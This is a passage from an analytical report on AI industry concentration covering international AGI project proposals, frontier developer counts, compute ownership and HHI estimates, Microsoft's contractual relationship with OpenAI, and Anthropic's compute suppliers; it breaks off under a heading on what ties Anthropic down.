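One of their suggestions is to limit a central project to safety testing and pre-training, the first long stage in which a model learns from broad data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Customers could choose among sellers, but no seller could train a frontier model that the project opposed, so in that sense there would be only one independent developer.

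The design also dates from 2024, before reinforcement learning became so important. Companies that adapted the project's models would now need a lot of compute for this later stage of training. They might become powerful developers again, or the project might take over that stage too and leave them little to do but sales. Hadshar and Davidson suggest instead keeping several full developers but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable model.

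Other plans would spread control among countries. Aschenbrenner wanted the US project to include Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies, modelled on the secret wartime agreement in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled work on nuclear weapons. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that Intelsat, the organisation through which governments built the first global communications satellite network, is a better model, because AGI, like satellites, would probably have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat also showed that the United States could gain more by sharing ownership of an important technology than by acting alone.

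Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out the plan in detail. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Unless the project approved, members would ban outside training runs above 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times what GPT-4 took by the estimate in *AI 2027*. The aim is a temporary monopoly that could slow down, without any single country controlling the result.

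The United States would own 52% of the project, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that kept the rules 10%. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no vote. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, when to release a model and what limits to put on its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

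The United States would need at least five other founders to agree to a major decision. If all eight other founders agreed, they and the United States would have 67% of the votes, which is barely enough. But if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and the only check on it would be the rule that five other founders must agree. The plan adds physical safeguards in case voting isn't enough. Half the compute would be outside the United States, every founder's leaders could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted parameters.

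The United States has little obvious reason to agree to this while it leads. Forethought argues that the project would let it share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The Netherlands and the other chip-making countries could also threaten to withhold supplies, which would be more believable if governments thought AGI was close and feared being left powerless without it. The plan's author tentatively favours it over private development and a purely American project, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. The author has become more hesitant since first drafting it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe.

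A narrower proposal in the same series would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research. Companies could still compete to build AI for forecasting, ethical deliberation and other helpful purposes. That would leave room for many more developers than a ban on all outside frontier training. But Forethought is unsure whether this restriction is technically possible, and a model that writes excellent software for a bank already has many of the skills needed for AI research.

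## Are there fewer frontier developers than before?

Most counts of AI developers had gone up by December 2026, though they depend heavily on how good a developer's model has to be for it to be included. Several times as many companies sell language models as in early 2024, but the group whose models are close to the best is still small, and a few large companies own a growing share of the compute that group needs.

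### More developers, mostly below the frontier

Between January 2024 and April 2026, the OECD's count of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Most of the 47 are not frontier developers, and the count would fall only to 43 if four of the leading companies closed.

The OECD has a narrower count, which includes only developers with a model on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier. That count rose from 2 to 8 in about three years. A model is on the frontier if no model of equal or higher quality costs less. To find these models, the OECD combines common benchmarks into a quality score and identifies the cheapest model at each level of quality every month. Four invented models show how this works.

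| Model | Quality score | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10 | Yes, because no other model is as good |
| B | 40 | $1 | Yes, because every better model costs more |
| C | 15 | 5 cents | Yes, because it is the cheapest |
| D | 55 | $12 | No, because A is both better and cheaper |

The total includes the maker of C, whose model is far behind, but excludes the maker of the second-best model. The rise from 2 to 8 is therefore good evidence that buyers have more worthwhile options, but weaker evidence about how many companies can train a leading model.

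Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. The number of companies and groups with a model there rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Seventy-five of the 85 made open models. The other 10 made closed ones, a number that had not changed since April. Since the best models have nearly all been closed, most of the new entrants joined below the frontier. The count includes every model developer that has ever appeared on OpenRouter, so it can't fall when one gives up.

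Model quality is a stricter test of which developers are at the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score with no upper limit. In Epoch AI's data for late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score of any released model, at 159. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each had a model within five points of it. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu AI were within ten points, which is roughly how much the top score had risen since the previous August. At least four developers were therefore close to the top and seven within reach of it, whereas in 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model.

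Sources differ on which companies count as frontier developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American "frontier champions" against a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Epoch AI lists five American developers, but it ranks companies by compute, and those with the most compute don't necessarily have the best models.

### Leaders change often, but customers mostly stay

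GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each had the highest quality score for about a year, according to Demirer and colleagues. Since April 2024 the top-scoring model has changed much more often. Usage has also shifted quickly between developers. Anthropic's share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter peaked at 50% in early 2025, and Google's was above 40% by the middle of the year. In late August xAI took a large share from both with a cheap coding model. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

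OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that it handles just under 1% of all inference. Its customers are disproportionately start-ups, nearly half of its recent traffic was programming, and its data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* has four authors, three of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to AI models, although the OpenRouter data come from public web pages.

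The changes in market share also make customers look more willing to switch than they are. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from another developer's customers. For example, Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly replaced older versions. In their data from Microsoft's cloud, about half of firms used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of those firms relied on a single model for over 90% of their usage. Because the market is growing so fast, a developer can lose its lead while keeping most of its customers if new business goes to its competitors.

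Revenue has shifted as well. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes OpenAI as the apparent winner until autumn 2025, then Google, and by spring 2026 Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the start of 2026 and $30 billion three months later.

Exact revenue shares would be misleading even if every developer published its sales, because developers have counted sales through other companies' clouds differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through those clouds as its own revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of such sales, according to Epoch AI.

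Prices have kept falling. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell much faster, by about a thousandfold in two years. But customers moved to better models as prices fell, so the average price they paid per token hardly changed during 2025. The OECD adds that agents use far more tokens per task, which can raise the total bill. Korinek and Vipra's comparison with the early digital platforms suggests that low prices may not last.

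### How far behind the challengers are

If the frontier were consolidating, challengers should be falling further behind. Epoch AI measures this regularly, with its newest results on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Two other estimates come from CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, and from a pseudonymous commentator, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

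| Models compared | Test | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and best closed | Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese and best American | Epoch Capabilities Index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and best American | Nine benchmarks, two of them private | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
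| Kimi K3 and best American | Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 and best American | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary score | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Best open-weight and best closed | Spatial reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight and best closed | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

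Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. It scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 similarly looks closest to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. K3 is further behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adjusts for benchmark difficulty.

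The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This generous rule gives the four-month lag. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap of eight points was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

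All these estimates measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level can give a much longer gap. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release.

News coverage has swung between extremes. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described K3's arrival in July as a sign that the eight-month US lead might have collapsed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap in scores fell to 6% from 9% a month earlier. A percentage gap can shrink because both sides are approaching the maximum score, so it can't be converted into months. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall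 behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Epoch AI's broad measure of how far open models lag has changed much less, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The October result for cybersecurity covers different skills, so it doesn't show that the overall lag has grown. Developers may also hold back their best models, which would make the true gap larger than any of these tests show.

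### Who owns and who uses the compute

Ownership of compute has become more concentrated while the number of developers has grown. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest data-centre companies held 71% of compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its figures come from chip sales, company accounts and analysts' estimates. Chips are counted by owner, so one that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

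According to the OECD, the three largest cloud providers hold 74% of the cloud market and Nvidia holds 90% of the market for graphics processors, but both figures are from 2023 and neither describes AI compute as a whole. At the end of 2025, the five largest owners of AI compute were Meta and four cloud providers. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, and the four cloud providers together owned about 60%.

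Nvidia's current share of AI compute is probably well below 90%. Chips designed by Google provide about three-quarters of the company's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Since Google holds about a quarter of the world total, those chips make up about 19% of it. Amazon's chips at a single site in Indiana add another 2.5%. That leaves at most 79% for Nvidia, before counting AMD, Huawei and the rest of Amazon's chips. Nvidia's four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, Epoch AI reports.

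Capital spending suggests that the largest owners will keep growing quickly. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) later projected $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $156 billion, almost exactly what Epoch AI had predicted. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly a fifteenth of the projected $770 billion.

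Frontier developers use less of the world's compute than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
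| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running at the time. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, advertising systems and other uses. In principle, that leaves plenty of compute for challengers to rent. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how their parent companies divide their chips.

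OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world total tripled. If two developers that together had 20% of world compute kept growing at OpenAI's rate, and the world total kept tripling each year, they would have half of it in a little over three years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but it thinks Anthropic's revenue growth is likely to lead to consolidation of compute.

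### Why the HHI gives different answers

For compute used by the five developers, the HHI is

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,220.

That is well above the US threshold of 1,800 but close to the 2,000 that five equal firms would have, so the five are fairly evenly matched. If Google DeepMind's compute were at the top of its range and the others' estimates stayed the same, the index would be only about 2,450.

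| What the index measures | Market | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used, end of 2025 | The five developers only | About 2,220 |
| Compute used, end of 2025 | All AI compute in operation | At least 325 |
| Compute owned, end of 2025 | The five largest owners only | About 2,300 to 2,900 |
| Compute owned, end of 2025 | The whole world | About 1,150 to 1,600 |
| Tokens processed, early 2025 peak | OpenRouter | At least 2,500 |

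The ownership figures are ranges because the shares for Google (25%) and Meta (10%) are rounded and the remaining 36% could be divided in different ways among Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The worldwide range also assumes that nobody else owns more than 5%.

Estimates of concentration differ most when they define the market differently. Counting only the five developers implies that nobody else could replace them, while counting all compute implies that a chip used to select advertisements competes with one used to train Claude. Neither is quite right, but the first is closer for customers who need the best model. When the market is defined in the same way for both, ownership of compute is at least as concentrated as its use.

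The figure for OpenRouter is high for another reason. Anthropic's 50% share alone contributed 2,500 points, yet Google took the lead within months. The HHI measures market shares at a single point in time, so a brief lead raises it as much as an equally large one that lasts for decades.

The index can also rise without a merger. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. Moving the first data centre's capacity from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table of users would raise the index by about 140 points, which is more than the 100-point limit for mergers, although both companies have added other compute since. SpaceXAI would still count as one of the five, but with half as much compute for its own models.

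A supplier's control could matter much more. If Google could direct both Anthropic's work and Google DeepMind's, the index for the five would be about 3,220. None of these measurements can show whether Google does direct Anthropic's work.

### What consolidation would look like

No authority has set a threshold for consolidation at the frontier, but past changes suggest some reasonable ones.

| Series | Recent level | Level that would suggest consolidation |
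|---|---|---|
| Developers within five points of the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index | At least 4 in May 2026 | 2 or fewer for well over a year |
| Lag of the best Chinese model on the same index | 7 months on average since 2023 | More than 14 months and still growing |
| HHI of compute used by the five developers | About 2,220 at the end of 2025 | Above 3,300 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of world compute | 15% to 20% at the end of 2025 | More than 50% |

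The first threshold requires a gap of well over a year. GPT-4 led for about a year before others caught up, and Chinese models have recovered from a 14-month lag, so only a longer gap would be new. Three equal firms would produce an HHI of 3,333. The five developers would reach that level if OpenAI and Anthropic each used 40% of the group's combined compute and the other three split the rest equally. At the end of 2025, the two leaders together used 48%.

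Either measure could change on its own for reasons other than consolidation. The number of developers near the top might fall because tighter export controls held back Chinese models, even if American developers stayed close together. The HHI for compute might rise because two companies needed far more compute to serve more customers. The best evidence of consolidation would be both changes together, because the companies left behind would then have less compute to catch up with. The OECD's total of 47 developers could keep rising even while this happened.

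## Did Microsoft's partnership give it control of OpenAI?

Counts of frontier developers include OpenAI as an independent company, although for years it rented its compute from Microsoft, which was also its largest investor. Microsoft's control over OpenAI depended on their contract, which the two companies have rewritten several times since 2019. For several years Microsoft could limit where OpenAI trained and sold its models, though it never had the power to run the company. It gave up most of its power to set those limits between January 2025 and April 2026.

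### How a cloud partnership works

In a cloud partnership, a cloud provider invests in an AI developer, which agrees to spend much of the money on the provider's services. The most detailed public account is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC ordered all five companies to hand over information, so its staff could read internal documents as well as press releases.

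Suppose a provider pays $1 billion for a stake in a developer, and the developer must spend $800 million of that money on the provider's cloud. If that computing costs the provider $500 million to supply, the stake's net cost is $700 million (1,000 − 800 + 500), and the provider can also report $800 million in new sales. The FTC's staff call this "circular spending". Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came as credits for its Azure cloud, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported, so Microsoft did not pay that part in cash. One provider reasoned in an internal document that it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

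The developer gets compute at a discount, sometimes a much larger one than the provider advertises. It also gets priority access to AI chips, which other developers were waiting months to rent from the major clouds in late 2023. The provider also sells the developer's models to its own business customers, which can save a young company years of building a sales force.

In return, the cloud provider receives shares or a right to profits. It usually gets a percentage of the developer's revenue too, and often a licence to use the developer's models in its own products. Some contracts also give it exclusivity, advance notice of important decisions or a place in the boardroom. At least one contract effectively stopped the developer from offering a better model through its own service than through its partner's cloud.

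Providers also learn a lot from their partners. According to the FTC, one received weekly figures on its partner's revenue, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Some contracts let one company's engineers work inside the other, which one participant called the main way of passing on technical knowledge.

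The report warns that a provider might withhold scarce compute from its partner's rivals, or use what it has learned to compete with the partner. Spending commitments, exclusivity and the work of adapting software to another cloud could also tie a developer to one provider. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, said in the agency's press release that such deals can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and two commissioners dissented from part of the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). For most of the internal documents, the published version also doesn't identify the company that wrote them. The report is good evidence of what these partnerships make possible, but it can't show how far Microsoft used each of these powers.

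### What each contract allowed

OpenAI's freedom to train and sell a model that Microsoft didn't want has changed with each version of the contract.

| Question | 2019 to 2024 | From January 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could OpenAI train on another company's machines? | Only if Microsoft agreed | Yes, if Microsoft chose not to supply the capacity | Yes | Yes |
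| Could it sell direct access to its models through another cloud? | No | No | Only to US national security customers | Yes, after releasing them on Azure |
| Could it cut Microsoft off from its newest models? | Yes, by declaring that it had built AGI | Yes, by declaring that it had built AGI | Not before 2033 | Not before 2033 |
| Could Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

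The last two rows show that the early contracts restricted Microsoft as well as OpenAI. Microsoft had good reasons of its own to renegotiate.

### The years of exclusivity

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion and becoming its exclusive cloud provider. By 2020 it had built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, which it ranked among the five most powerful publicly known machines. When the companies extended the partnership in January 2023, they confirmed that Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, would run all of OpenAI's research, products and developer services. Microsoft's total commitment grew to about $13 billion. In exchange, it could receive a share of OpenAI's profits, up to a reported limit of $92 billion.

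An exclusive supplier can hold a developer back unintentionally by building data centres too slowly. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was short of AI capacity. By October, according to press coverage that the FTC cites, OpenAI's leaders were complaining that Microsoft wasn't supplying servers fast enough. OpenAI had begun using Oracle's machines by then, but as an extension of Azure and with Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft had the most power over OpenAI during this period, when it could have delayed or prevented a training run that needed more chips than it was willing to provide.

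Microsoft had much less say over how OpenAI was run. A non-profit board controlled the company, and Microsoft had no vote on it. The investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until March 2023.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did and could not veto it. Within three days Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

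Nadella explained at the time why the offer was believable. If OpenAI disappeared, he said, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The employees' letter carried much more weight because they could move to a company that already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the machines it ran on. Microsoft couldn't choose OpenAI's chief executive, but it could make the board's choice very damaging to OpenAI. The employees' loyalty to Altman mattered at least as much, because Microsoft could not have done this if they had supported the board.

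After the crisis, Microsoft received an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators were looking at the partnership, and said it would continue to receive information from OpenAI.

### The AGI clause

Under the original terms, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that OpenAI built before AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and its non-profit board had the right to decide when the company had built one. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the non-profit's control.

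The OpenAI board's power to declare AGI made Microsoft's licence hard to value. Suppose the licence would otherwise last seven years, and that at the start of each year there is a 10% chance that the board declares AGI and so ends Microsoft's access to OpenAI's newest models. Microsoft can then expect to have that access for about 4.7 of the seven years. If AGI seems closer and the chance is 30% a year, it can expect only about 2.1 years.

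The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power even if it never used it. Using it would have been risky while Microsoft was the exclusive compute supplier, because the board would have started a dispute with the company OpenAI needed to run its AGI. Microsoft could also have gone to court over whether the system met the definition of AGI. The threat to use the clause became more credible as OpenAI found other suppliers, which may be one reason Microsoft wanted to change it.

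The October 2025 contract greatly weakened the AGI clause. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if AGI came first. Confirmation would still end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Azure's exclusive right to provide direct access to the models. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

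In April 2026 the companies ended that exclusivity and fixed the payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods, so AGI may still affect Microsoft's access to those methods. Nothing else of much commercial importance seems to depend on AGI.

Under the original clause, if OpenAI had pulled far ahead of everyone else, it could have kept its best system from every other company. Now Microsoft, which has several times as many employees and one of the world's largest stocks of chips, has a right to use that system until the end of 2032. This would make it harder for OpenAI to gain a decisive strategic advantage on its own.

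### How OpenAI bought its way out

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to build its own data centres with Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and others. Microsoft agreed to replace its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could use other suppliers if Microsoft chose not to provide the capacity.

OpenAI also wanted to become a more ordinary company, because its limits on profits and unusual structure made it harder to raise the money it needed. This gave Microsoft a veto, since OpenAI couldn't reorganise its ownership without agreeing with Microsoft on what would replace Microsoft's right to profits. The negotiations lasted about a year.

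In the settlement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. Microsoft received a 27% stake, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code*. Employees and other investors held 47%. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% but kept the right to appoint and remove the board.

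OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, about 19 times what Microsoft had committed to invest in it. Each company also gained some independence from the other. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, so OpenAI could now rent it from anyone, and Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

Under one major remaining restriction, developers who wanted to build on OpenAI's models through a cloud provider had to use Azure, except for US national security customers. Many businesses prefer to buy AI from the cloud they already use, so OpenAI was losing potential sales to rivals whose models Amazon and Google could offer. The amendment of 27 April 2026 lifted the restriction, and OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, including that of Amazon, which is also an investor. Microsoft's licence is no longer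 exclusive. In exchange, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

OpenAI still pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, which works like a sales tax. If a query costs half a cent to answer and the payment takes 20% of revenue, OpenAI has to charge 0.625 cents to break even, while a rival without this obligation can charge half a cent. The April amendment capped the total, which weakens this effect. Once OpenAI reaches the cap, it owes nothing on further sales. And if it expects to reach the cap anyway, an extra sale today only brings forward a payment it would have made later.

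### Whether OpenAI's dependence ended

OpenAI may have depended on Microsoft only while nobody else would pay for its compute. The timing supports this, since Microsoft gave up exclusivity in stages as other companies offered OpenAI money and data centres.

Microsoft's accounts support this too. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* points out that Microsoft finances part of its own AI revenue by investing in its largest AI customer. That investment explains little of the revenue now, though it was an important concern in the early years. Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of its $13 billion commitment by September 2025, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. By June 2026 it had paid $11.9 billion, only $300 million more. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił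 na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, citing Microsoft's annual report, says the company's agreements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion over the year to June 2026. Nearly all of that money must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

The other reading is that Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept everything it wanted. It still owns 27% of OpenAI, a stake CentrumXP values at $135 billion. It can use OpenAI's models through 2032 without paying, and Nadella told investors in April that "we fully plan to exploit it", according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*. OpenAI also has to release its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.

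Most of these rights give Microsoft income or technology but no power to block OpenAI's actions. The exception is first release, and its importance depends on the length of Azure's head start, which the announcement doesn't specify. A week would hardly matter, but four months could cover most of the time a leading model usually stays ahead.

Microsoft's accounts also suggest that it doesn't control OpenAI. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports OpenAI as an equity-method investment, so Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses. American accounting rules generally require this when an investor has significant influence over a company but doesn't control it. If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it would have to include all of OpenAI's revenue and debts in its own accounts. But accountants judge control mainly by votes and formal rights, so their test wouldn't take the 2024 server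 shortage into account.

OpenAI's need for compute is therefore more important than Microsoft's shares. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, according to its quarterly filing (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI had planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. The $10 billion includes a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as payments for Azure, but it suggests Microsoft still supplies a large part of OpenAI's compute, perhaps more than half. In late October, OpenAI still planned to make the $250 billion of Azure purchases, according to *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026). At $10 billion a quarter, those purchases would take more than six years.

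OpenAI has the right to leave Azure but couldn't do so quickly. No other provider is likely to have enough spare capacity, and OpenAI has promised to pay for Azure even if it finds a better supplier.

### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

The partnership has also made Microsoft dependent on OpenAI. Newsquawk reports that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June 2026. It provided about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue that year and about 11% in the following quarter, more than Xbox or search and advertising did.

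Future sales were even more concentrated. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had signed contracts with business customers for $625 billion of services not yet delivered. OpenAI accounted for 45% of that, or about $280 billion, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Microsoft's earnings call. An analyst on the call worried that these contracts lasted two and a half years on average, while Microsoft expects its machines to last six. Managers replied that many contracts for AI chips cover the chips' whole working life.

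Which company would suffer more from a break depends on how scarce compute is. When Microsoft (2026) reported its results in April, customers wanted more capacity than it had. If OpenAI left or failed to pay under those conditions, Microsoft could rent most of the machines to others, as the provider in the FTC's report expected to do with its own. OpenAI would have much more trouble replacing them. In a glut, OpenAI could easily find other suppliers, while Microsoft would own many chips that nobody else needed.

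Microsoft has been preparing to rely less on OpenAI. It offers customers Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's, and in early 2026 the number of customers using both doubled in three months. It also trains its own models. The first ones it presented to investors in April did narrower jobs, such as transcribing speech and making images. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June Microsoft was building frontier models and was free to compete with OpenAI directly. In November it released more of its own models, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026).

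Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to compete a little less hard. If Microsoft wins a customer who would have brought OpenAI $100 in profit, it loses $27 through its stake. It would still usually gain, because it keeps all the profit on its own model. The licence may matter more, because Microsoft can use OpenAI's models for free until the end of 2032 and so has less reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on matching them. Microsoft has still started to build its own models, and if it reaches the frontier before the licence ends, the partnership will have helped to create another frontier developer.

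## Anthropic's several backers and the investors that rivals share

Anthropic buys computing power from several competing suppliers, whereas OpenAI started with one cloud provider and spent years negotiating the right to use others. By November 2026 Anthropic had large compute contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and the first three also owned part of the company. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to control Anthropic, though it still needs most of them to keep delivering computing power.

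### From one large backer to several

Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. In April 2026 it invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, tied to "certain commercial milestones". Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. By the end of June Amazon had paid $5 billion of the promised $20 billion, bringing its total to $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

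Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion of further financing (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $15 billion between them, and Anthropic had agreed to buy up to 1 gigawatt of Microsoft's computing capacity and a similar amount based on Nvidia's chips (Axios, *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia*, 2025).

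The table combines Zinner's account of the contracts with later figures from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | $11.0 billion | If Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
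| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft seriously breaks the contract, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | About $37 billion at full capacity | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on additional capacity using Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

### What ties Anthropic down

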